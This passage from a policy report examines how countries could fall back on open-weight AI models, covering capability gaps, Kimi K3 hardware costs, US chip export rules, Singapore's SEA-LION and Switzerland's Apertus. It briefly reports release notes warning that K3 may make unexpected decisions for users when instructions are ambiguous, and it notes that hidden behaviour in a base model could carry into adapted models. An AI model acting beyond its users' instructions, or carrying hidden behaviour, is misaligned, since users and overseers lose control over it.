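When the best closed model can handle tasks of up to twelve hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 could, the corresponding open model would handle tasks of up to about seven. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours.

Mozilla, which has campaigned for open software for decades, is too optimistic here. A model that completes a task half the time isn't reliable enough for a tax office. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's staff got much worse results when they tried AI on their own work. The staff gave six models eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, with one attempt each and no human help. No model met Epoch's standards reliably. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those.

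The lack of human help probably explains much of the difference. An official who reads every translation before it goes out can tolerate a model that makes more mistakes, because the mistakes do little harm beyond the time it takes to correct them. So can a programmer who uses a model to review a few hundred lines of code and then decides which of the reported problems to act on. In both cases the work comes in short pieces and somebody checks each one.

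K3 is also good enough for sorting logs, since GLM-5.2, a weaker model, was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation in July. Interconnects predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that companies will use open models for more and more of their repetitive automation. It has argued elsewhere that the best closed models keep "unlocking even more valuable tasks" while open ones make the older tasks cheap.

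GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model, falls furthest behind closed models on long unsupervised work. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared it with closed models on seventy short hacking exercises and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on the short exercises, but was nearly seven months behind on the long attacks. In one of these, "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

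In K3's release notes, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends setting explicit limits. Splitting long jobs into short ones and checking each result can avoid some of these problems, but a country would need staff to do this.

Finding new vulnerabilities also requires a frontier model, although the joint test is only indirect evidence of this. ExploitBench gives the model the location of a flaw and tests whether it can build the attack. A team looking for unknown flaws in its power grid's software needs a model that can also find them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. Nobody has reported anything comparable for K3, and it did not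 complete a single attack even when given the flaw, which suggests that a security team would have noticed the loss of Mythos 5 at once.

### A floor without parity

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that an older local model gives cyber defenders a minimum level of capability but not parity with attackers. The claim about parity is easy to accept, because an attacker using the best closed model with its safeguards off would have had a model that reached step 28.5, while a defender using K3 would have had one that reached step 17.

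K3's abilities are fixed, so a defender can count on still having them next year. How much protection they provide depends on the attacker. Many criminals can get only the models that anyone can download, so a defender who keeps up with the newest open weights has a model as good as theirs. But K3 may be far too weak to defend against a foreign intelligence service with access to a frontier model.

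Even a fallback model with limited capability is worth having. In the campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski review, attackers got in through familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March that attacks by AI models were usually noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model a few months behind can help defenders fix such weaknesses and detect such attacks. K3's record of one success in ten attempts is also less of a limitation for defenders, because a security team can run it ten times against a copy of its own network and needs only one success to find a way in.

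Woodward and Rogoyski also describe the remaining gap as narrowing. UK AISI's figures supported this in the summer. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the models of spring and early summer 2026. But by October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had found GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model, 6 to 7 months behind on a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests. The two measurements use different tests, so they don't prove that the gap grew. However, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April, and UK AISI had warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat them. Judging by GLM-5.3's score of 160, against 171 for the best closed models, they hadn't yet.

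### If no newer weights arrive

All of this assumes that the country keeps downloading new models. Suppose instead that it stored K3 in July 2026 and nothing newer ever came. Epoch AI has measured how fast the closed frontier moves. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the record score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year, up from 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. K3 started 5.2 points behind Fable 5, so after *t* years the gap in points would be

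5.2 + 14*t*.

| Time since K3's release | Points behind | Months behind | An older model about that far behind Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 5 | 4 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) |
| 6 months | 12 | 10 | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| 12 months | 19 | 16 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| 24 months | 33 | 28 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |

After two years, the country would be like someone who still had only GPT-4o when Fable 5 came out. GPT-4o could translate a letter and summarise a report, but it would have been no use for running a long coding project by itself or attacking a modern browser.

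The frontier has lately been moving faster than the formula assumes. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put K3 about 17 points behind less than four months after K3's release, while the formula predicts a gap of just under 10. Epoch had changed its scoring method in the meantime, but the change moved scores by only about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call the result a single data point, and progress could slow again, but planners should probably treat the table as the mild case.

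A country that keeps using the same model falls a day further behind closed models every day. Closed models had passed K3's level by 5 March on Epoch's index and by 23 April on the index Raschka used, so on 3 December a country still using K3 was between seven and nine months behind. A country that had replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro was three months behind, provided it had machines large enough to run either model.

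Ageing will do little harm to K3's usefulness for translation, because the task will be the same in 2028 as in 2026. It will be a nuisance in work that depends on recent facts, such as laws passed after K3's training ended, though staff can add the new text to their prompts. Cyber defence will suffer most, because attackers will keep getting newer models whether or not Beijing lets Moonshot publish another one.

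## The United Arab Emirates and the hardware a local model needs

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so a country can keep a copy on a single hard disk. But running the model for a whole civil service requires a room full of accelerators, and most of the suitable ones are American. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has spent more on AI infrastructure than almost any other country that depends on foreign providers, yet the US government sets the terms on which it buys its chips.

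### Memory for 2.8 trillion parameters

An accelerator runs at full speed only on weights in its own fast memory, so memory decides the smallest machine that can run a model. To get the size of the weights in bytes, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by eight:

- 16 bits: 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 terabytes
- 8 bits: 2.8 terabytes
- 4 bits: 1.4 terabytes

Fewer bits mean coarser rounding. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. Moonshot published K3 at 4 bits and applied the rounding during the later stages of training, which limits the loss of quality. Converting K3 to 4 bits therefore saves no space, as a commenter on Hugging Face explained to someone who hoped to fit it into 640 gigabytes. According to Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, the actual file is larger than 1.4 terabytes because blocks of weights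 also need scaling numbers and the model has other parts, such as the one that handles images.

K3 uses only a small part of these weights at a time. Its layers contain 896 "experts", or groups of weights, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Processing a token therefore takes about as much computation as in a model with 104 billion parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

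AMD (2026) ran K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X accelerators. Each has 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 0.74 terabytes free after loading the weights. Eight of Nvidia's H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, have a total of 1.1 terabytes, which is too little to hold the weights. *Kimi K3* (2026), the set-up guide for vLLM, a free program that serves models to many users, therefore uses two H200 servers.

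The model uses the free memory to store intermediate results for every token in users' conversations, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. Assuming these results take 50 kilobytes per token, a case file of 100,000 tokens needs 5 gigabytes, and AMD's server can hold about 150 such files at once. K3's design keeps the stored results small, but a few hundred officials working on long files could still fill the memory.

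Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators joined by very fast links because, as Hyperstack explains, the model runs more efficiently on a large group. Eight separate AMD servers, with 64 accelerators in total, would each need a copy of the weights. The copies would take up 12.5 of the servers' combined 18.4 terabytes of memory, leaving about 6 for users. If the same accelerators worked as one machine, they would need roughly one copy, leaving nearly 17 terabytes.

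The large group is also faster, because each accelerator holds about 14 experts per layer instead of 112 and handles those experts' work for all the users at once. Fetching a weight from memory takes much longer than multiplying by it, so an accelerator gets far more done if it uses each fetched weight for hundreds of tokens. The accelerators need the fast links because they exchange results at every layer.

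### A model for 50,000 officials

Suppose a government wants K3 to help 50,000 officials read and draft documents. The cost depends on assumptions like these:

- Each official makes 20 requests per working day, with 3,000 tokens of input (four or five pages) and 500 tokens of output each.
- Everyone works the same eight hours, and the load at the busiest time is twice the average.
- Each accelerator produces 500 output tokens a second while also processing the inputs.
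- An accelerator costs $50,000 and draws 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. These are the upper ends of Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000, which costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts.
- The government buys twice as many accelerators as it needs and keeps half in a second building.
- The machines last four years, yearly maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.
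- Fifteen engineers cost $150,000 a year each.

The officials make a million requests a day, which produce 500 million output tokens. That averages about 17,400 tokens a second over the working day, with a peak of 34,700. If each accelerator produces 500 tokens a second, the government needs 70 accelerators for the peak, which fit in nine servers of eight.

The assumed speed matters most, and it looks cautious. Each token takes about 208 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of the 104 billion parameters in use. At the busiest time, the system handles about 243,000 input and output tokens a second, so each of the 72 accelerators performs about 700 trillion operations a second. That is about a seventh of an MI355X's rated speed for 8-bit numbers. Experienced operators should exceed this speed, though a ministry's first installation might not.

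The second column of the table repeats the calculation for a hypothetical smaller model with 100 billion parameters, a tenth of which are used for each token. It assumes ten times the speed and a team of six engineers.

| | Kimi K3 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.56 terabytes | 0.1 terabytes (8 bits) |
| Accelerators for the busiest time | 72 | 8 (one server) |
| Accelerators including the duplicate set | 144 | 16 |
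| Purchase price | $7.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Power | 260 kilowatts | 29 kilowatts |
| Yearly cost, with the purchase spread over four years | $5.1 million | $1.2 million |

K3 would cost about $100 per official per year. Staff account for three-quarters of the smaller model's cost, so a government that can't afford even that model won't save much by choosing cheaper chips. K3 also fits on one server, but at the assumed speed that server could support fewer than 6,000 of the 50,000 officials.

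Over four years, the K3 installation costs about $20 million, near the bottom of Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Their estimate covers critical infrastructure as well as government. Use could also be much heavier than in this example, where each official uses 70,000 tokens a day, because a software agent working for hours can use millions. Processing ten times as many tokens would raise the purchase price to $72 million and the power needed to 2.6 megawatts. A small buyer may also pay well above the bulk price.

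Renting access to the model would be cheaper. Northflank (2026) lists Moonshot's own price as $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million input tokens that Moonshot's service has recently processed. At those rates, the officials' use over 250 working days would cost at least $2.1 million a year, and the actual bill would be higher because new input costs more. The local copy therefore costs up to $3 million a year more than renting. Much of that difference pays for idle machines, since officials work about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours and half the accelerators are duplicates.

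### What the UAE has bought, and on what terms

The UAE could pay for this many times over. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A framework with the United States provides for a campus of data centres that would draw 5 gigawatts, about 19,000 times as much power as the K3 installation above. At the power figures used there, that is enough for around three million accelerators, more than any fallback needs. The campus is an industrial project meant to bring frontier AI companies to the Gulf.

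The country also produces open-weight models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. An Abu Dhabi university and G42, the emirate's leading AI company, released K2 Think in 2025. The model is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. It has 32 billion parameters, so even at 16 bits it needs only 64 gigabytes and fits on one modern accelerator. Its developers started from Qwen 2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Through projects like these, the UAE gains people who know how to train and run models. The models themselves are less useful as a fallback, because K3 is much stronger than either and anyone can download it.

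The chips are harder to secure. In 2025 the United States reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia accelerators, subject to export licences. On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and a list of approved companies. Freifeld (2026) reported in the Reuters article *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the list includes G42, its affiliate Core42 and the local operations of American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The department also promised to "favorably review" applications to supply MGX, an Emirati investment company.

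The rule moved the UAE into a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, that face the lightest controls. The UAE is the only one in the group that does not belong to the international export control agreements. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

Despite the UAE's new status, AI chips exported there still need a licence unless the recipient and all the end users are on the approved list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains, but suppliers still have to check who will use the goods and for what.

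In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that Commerce justified the upgrade partly by citing the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology. Earlier licences for G42 were contentious because the company might serve Chinese customers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule on similar grounds. She also pointed out that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

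### If the licences stopped

The US Commerce Department wrote the approved list and can change it. If it removed every Emirati name, accelerators that the Emirati government owns and runs would keep working, because ordinary chips do not require the manufacturer's authorization to operate.

Broken parts would be a slower problem. If 10% of the accelerators failed each year, a deliberately high guess, the 144 in the example would take more than six years to fall to the 72 needed at the busiest time. The duplicate set would also serve as spares. The government would still have to stock power supplies, fans and network switches, which can stop a whole server when they fail and are cheap to buy in advance.

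Drivers and other supporting software would keep working too, but they would become outdated. vLLM's K3 package for Nvidia chips is built only for CUDA 13, the latest generation of Nvidia's software, and not for CUDA 12.9. A country that lost access to Nvidia's updates while still on the older software could keep running its current model but would have trouble installing K3. Skilled engineers might be able to adapt the package, but without them the country might be unable to run K3 even on good chips.

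Anything that a foreign company operates could stop within hours. Eight of the companies that Reuters named as exempt in the UAE are American, and they would have to obey an American order just as Anthropic did in June. If one of them controls the accounts, encryption keys and management software in an Emirati data centre, the government could take over the building and still be unable to use the machines. The number of chips in the UAE is therefore a poor guide to how many it could use after a withdrawal. But to have a fallback that its own staff could run, the country would need to set aside only a tiny fraction of the chips it may import.

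An American cut-off looks unlikely at present. The US Commerce Department praised the UAE's help during this year's strikes on Iran and noted that the UAE has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. Few other dependent states have that kind of leverage. The leverage also depends on good relations, so the UAE can't rely on it when relations are bad and it most needs a fallback.

### American chip rules since November 2026

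Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries' data centres. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to close this gap.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100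 chips or 300 MI355Xs, about twice the K3 installation in the example.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that starts selling that much computing to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres that were already selling it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

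None of this stops a ministry from running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines for its own staff. The restriction depends on who uses the computing power, and Moonshot gets none when a health ministry runs K3. The rule could still affect a dependent state later. Commerce wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, and those companies make the strongest open-weight models. If the rule works, it may slow the release of new ones.

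Under another part of the rule, five dependent states (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need licences for advanced chips, because Commerce thinks people there may pass them on illegally. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries covering much of the Middle East and Central Asia. A ministry in Portugal or Chile can still buy accelerators for itself without a licence. But Commerce can add countries to the list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status.

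In the five named countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement as long as the suppliers report the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while the Indonesian government needs one for the 144 accelerators in the example. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, because American companies are easier to supervise and punish. But it works against a country planning a fallback, because the easiest machines to get are the ones that an American order could shut off.

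### Location checks, remote disabling and Chinese chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to help enforce the rules by requiring exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away.

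A location check does not by itself stop a chip from working, but a fallback system kept offline for security could not respond to one. Remote disabling would be far more serious. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a new digitally signed permit every few months and slow down or stop without it. A fallback built on such chips would last only until the permit expired, however many spare parts the country had. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them. A government buying accelerators now should find out whether they need to contact an outside server to keep working, and keep some older ones that don't.

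The main alternative comes from China, where Huawei introduced CloudMatrix 384 in 2025. It links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators into one machine, which can do more calculations per second than the 72-chip Nvidia system it competed with but uses about four times the power. This would be a severe drawback for a 5-gigawatt campus, but for the K3 installation in the example it would mean about a megawatt and an extra $1 million a year for electricity, which a government could afford.

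Software and American law are bigger obstacles. Ascend chips do not run Nvidia's software, and all four accelerators on vLLM's list of verified hardware for K3 are American. K3 may still run on Ascend chips, but a buyer would probably need more help from Huawei. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. Using them would also risk the UAE's access to Nvidia chips. A country that had already lost access to American chips would risk less by buying Chinese ones, but it would then depend on Beijing.

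### Sovereign AI as a product

Because governments want control, American companies now sell "sovereign AI", usually as a package of chips, cloud software and models for use inside the buyer's country. A July 2026 report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI examined such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes the report's finding that these offers often keep buyers dependent on American technology. Buyers get more say over where their data is stored and whose law applies, but no more control over the underlying technology.

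The Trump administration promotes these packages abroad. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes a programme in which groups of companies assemble them and Washington helps with diplomacy and loans. Chavez, who has held policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, thinks control over how a system is set up and used may be enough for some countries. A government that mainly wants to keep medical records inside the country, or to set its own rules for how officials use AI, may get what it needs. Countries with little money also have few other choices, and Chinese companies increasingly offer them complete systems at affordable prices.

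The vendors also have a good economic case. The K3 example needs fifteen engineers and leaves most of its machines idle most of the time. A company that serves many customers can spread the engineers and machines across them, and it can replace a failed part or install a new model without any work from the ministry.

The packages are much weaker protection against a withdrawal. Chavez notes that the White House has not guaranteed uninterrupted access, or offered any right to keep operating if American policy changes. It also hasn't said whether buyers may run Chinese models on these systems, which matters for anyone who plans to fall back on K3. Several American companies raised the risk of a cut-off when Commerce asked for comments on the programme, probably because their foreign customers had asked about it. American courts can also order a provider to hand over data it controls, wherever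 it is stored. Customers can limit what the provider is able to hand over by holding the encryption keys themselves, but this doesn't remove the courts' power to order it.

Chavez recommends clearer rules on when the US government can suspend a service, and a practical right for customers to leave. For the most sensitive work, he thinks the strongest protection is an operator under domestic control. A government that has already bought a package can test how much it depends on the vendor by disconnecting the system from the vendor's network for two weeks and seeing what stops working.

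## Singapore's SEA-LION: a national model built on foreign weights

A model that a country can run on its own machines may still perform poorly in the country's languages. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an American open-weight model, scores 71 out of 100 on a set of tests in Indonesian, but only 22 in Tamil and 5 in Burmese. AI Singapore, a national programme founded in 2017, takes foreign models like this one and trains them further on Southeast Asian text. It publishes the results as SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network.

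A S$70 million programme (about US$52 million) to build up AI research and train local talent funds both SEA-LION and another national model, MERaLiON. A*STAR announced the programme in December 2023 in *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative*. Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, says in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

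### Which foreign models AI Singapore has used

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. They had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and could process only about three pages of text at a time. Every later version started from another developer's weights.

| Version | Date | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None | AI Singapore |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta (United States) |
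| 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | Meta and Google (United States) |
| 4 | August 2025 | Gemma 3 | Google |
| 4 | November 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) |
| 4 | February 2026 | Apertus | Swiss public institutions |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 | Alibaba and Google |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 | Nvidia (United States) |

LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a third-party directory, also lists a version 5 from November 2026, built on Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma models, but gives no test scores for it.

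The published reasons for these choices are technical. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because it did best on multilingual tests among models of its size (*SEA-LION*, 2025). William Tjhi of AI Singapore adds that Gemma has a better tokenizer, the program that splits text into units the model can process, for the region's languages (Google DeepMind, *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*). Qwen3 already covered 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba helped with the training, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

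That headline makes the change sound more like a switch of allegiance than it was, as does the subtitle of *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026), which describes SEA-LION as swapping Llama for Qwen. AI Singapore had released a Gemma version three months before the Qwen one, and it kept using both Gemma and Qwen.

### How to adapt a base model

The first stage is continued pre-training. The team has the model predict each next token in a large amount of new text and adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Too much new material can make a model lose skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ng and colleagues therefore tested different mixtures in small trials before settling on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. They trained version 3 on 200 billion tokens of this mixture, using eight rented Amazon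 servers with 64 accelerators in total. Training took about six days for Llama and ten for Gemma.

After this stage, a model is good at continuing text but worse at following instructions. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains it on pairs of requests and good answers. Version 3 was trained on about 9.5 million pairs, mostly mathematics, reasoning and code in English, and then on another 7.3 million, mostly in regional languages. Larger Gemma and Qwen models generated 5 million of the second set, so foreign models supplied much of the instruction-tuning data as well as the base model.

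The team then trained version 3 to prefer better answers over worse ones. They also merged the weights of several related models, including the original Llama and Gemma, to recover abilities that the training had weakened.

Version 4.8 replaced much of the instruction tuning with distillation from a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. SEA-LION writes an answer, and the larger model, called the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. For every token, the training reduces the quantity

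Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that SEA-LION gives to a possible token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability, and the sum runs over possible tokens. The result is zero when the two agree and large when SEA-LION favours a token that the teacher gives a low probability. Because SEA-LION writes the answers itself, the corrections apply to mistakes it actually makes.

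None of this needs much hardware. According to AI Singapore's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the larger of the two new models has 120 billion parameters. Its continued pre-training used 33.5 billion tokens and ran for just under eight days on 32 Nvidia H200 accelerators. Distillation took another day on about 112 accelerators, most of them running the teacher or generating answers. The total is roughly 8,700 accelerator-hours, or $87,000 at a deliberately high price of $10 an hour.

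Staff cost far more. The report credits about forty contributors. If they all worked on it full time, they would cost $6 million a year at the $150,000 assumed for each engineer in the K3 example. For comparison, Lawfare puts the cost of TAIDE, Taiwan's Llama-based national model, at $7.4 million.

### Scores before and after

AI Singapore evaluates its models on SEA-HELM, a set of tests it developed with native speakers. The tests cover grammar, translation, reasoning, local culture and recognising unsafe requests, among other things. In the 2025 paper's tests in Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, adaptation raised Llama 3.1's score from 41.5 to 61.8 and Gemma 2's from 55.3 to 69.4. Both models also improved on a separate set of English tests.

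AI Singapore has since changed the tests and added languages, so the scores for version 4.8 are not comparable with those. On 15 September 2026, the 120-billion-parameter model and its unmodified base scored as follows:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
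| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Burmese and Tamil account for more than 60% of the average gain. The improvement was small in Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled well. The smaller, 30-billion-parameter model gained less, rising from 46.9 to 51.6, and remained close to useless in Burmese, where it scored 10.6.

The choice of base model still matters a great deal after adaptation. In the 2025 results, unmodified Gemma 2 scored 52 on the main Tamil language tasks, while the adapted Llama scored 44. A country could sometimes gain more by downloading a different model than by spending months improving the one it has.

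Nemotron's tokenizer is another limit that training cannot remove. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer for the same text. A government office working in Tamil would therefore need roughly five times the computing power to process the same documents, and each would take up five times as much of the model's context. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because changing it means changing the parts of the model that turn tokens into numbers and back.

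Neither the 2025 paper nor the version 4.8 report compares SEA-LION with a closed model. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* says the Gemma 3 version ranked fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM, but a ministry cannot tell from a rank how much worse its Thai letters would get if it lost Claude or ChatGPT. It could find out by running the same tests on SEA-LION and the closed model while it still has access to the closed one.

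### The bases of other national models

Many other governments also take Singapore's approach of building on open-weight models. The Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its first edition, with data to January 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 17 were building from scratch, 19 were building on an open-weight base and 4 were doing both.

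Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, breaks down the base models the projects used in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The 23 projects that used a base model account for 36 reported uses, because some used more than one.

| Origin of the base | Uses | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Llama 14, Gemma 6, Whisper (a speech-recognition model) 3 | 64% |
| France | Mistral 7 | 19% |
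| China | Qwen 5 | 14% |

Saudi Arabia, Greece and Chile built on Llama, and Poland and Bulgaria on Mistral. Chavez found no new national model based on Mistral after February 2025, despite a year of talk about European sovereignty.

The projects in the index began using Chinese base models only in 2025. The index lists SEA-LION as a Qwen-based project from 2023, but that is the year it launched, and its first Qwen version came two years later. The other four projects built on Chinese models began in 2025, two in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the UAE.

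By August 2026, the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign base models were still American. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 14 of the 25 model projects that named their base model used Llama. Those 14 are in an awkward position because Meta kept its leading 2026 model closed. The share of national models trained from scratch reached a record of about 40%, partly because governments feared losing access to foreign suppliers.

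### SEA-LION as a fallback

If every foreign provider withdrew, the published SEA-LION models would keep working, because each file includes everything the model took from its foreign base model. Hardware is not a major obstacle either. AI Singapore's model card for the larger May 2026 model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, lists a memory requirement of about 51 gigabytes. That fits on one H200 GPU, while Kimi K3 needs sixteen of them.

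SEA-LION's small size limits its ability. It should be adequate for translating or summarising documents in the region's main languages, at least if someone checks the output, but it is no substitute for K3 on hard coding tasks. Adapting K3 itself would take much more hardware. Training all of a model's weights typically requires around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for K3 means about 45 terabytes, or the memory of more than 300 H200s. A country with less hardware may have to choose between a strong model it can't adapt and a weaker one trained on its own languages.

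The model needs more safety work before it can be trusted. The same model card says that it "has not been aligned for safety" and that AI Singapore did not test it against hostile prompts. However, AI Singapore does publish separate models that screen requests. Further training can have uneven effects on safety. In version 4.8, the score for recognising unsafe material rose from 0 to 66 in Tamil but fell from 55 to 49 in Indonesian. Hidden behaviour in the base model could also carry over into the adapted model.

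AI Singapore can use its skills, data and tests to make a new base model more useful, but it still depends on foreign developers to train and publish that model.

Defenders of the approach can reply that changing base models takes little work, and SEA-LION's record supports them. Since 2024, AI Singapore has used bases from five developers in three countries. The instruction data and tests carry over between bases, and Ng and colleagues showed that the same recipe improved two quite different models. When Meta closed its new model, AI Singapore had already moved to other bases. New suppliers also keep appearing. In October, The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026) covered Beam, the first open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection.

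Switching base models is a convincing answer to the loss of one supplier, or even of all the suppliers in one country. It doesn't work if the United States and China both stop releasing strong open models, because SEA-LION has always switched to a recently published model. Apertus would probably remain, but AI Singapore's version of it has only 8 billion parameters. The team could still train its last good base model on new laws and vocabulary, but would struggle to make it much better at reasoning.

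Singapore can prepare for losing access to foreign models by storing the finished SEA-LION models, the base models they were built on, the large models used as teachers, and the training data. With one of those teachers, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on its own machines, the SEA-LION team could keep making small models for particular ministries for years, though it could not expect them to be much better than Nemotron.

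## Switzerland's Apertus: a national model trained from scratch

Apertus is a language model that Swiss public institutions trained without starting from anyone else's weights. The country's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it on 2 September 2025. Their press release, *Apertus* (2025), describes it as a building block for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools.

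Switzerland could train another Apertus even if all foreign developers stopped publishing new base models, whereas Singapore needs those models to keep making SEA-LION much better. But when Apertus was released, it was weaker than several models that anyone could download for free.

### How the Swiss trained it

The *Apertus* technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They handle only text, up to about 65,000 tokens at once.

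The team trained the models on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 accelerators. Training the larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of these over several months. The report names a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, most from the three institutions.

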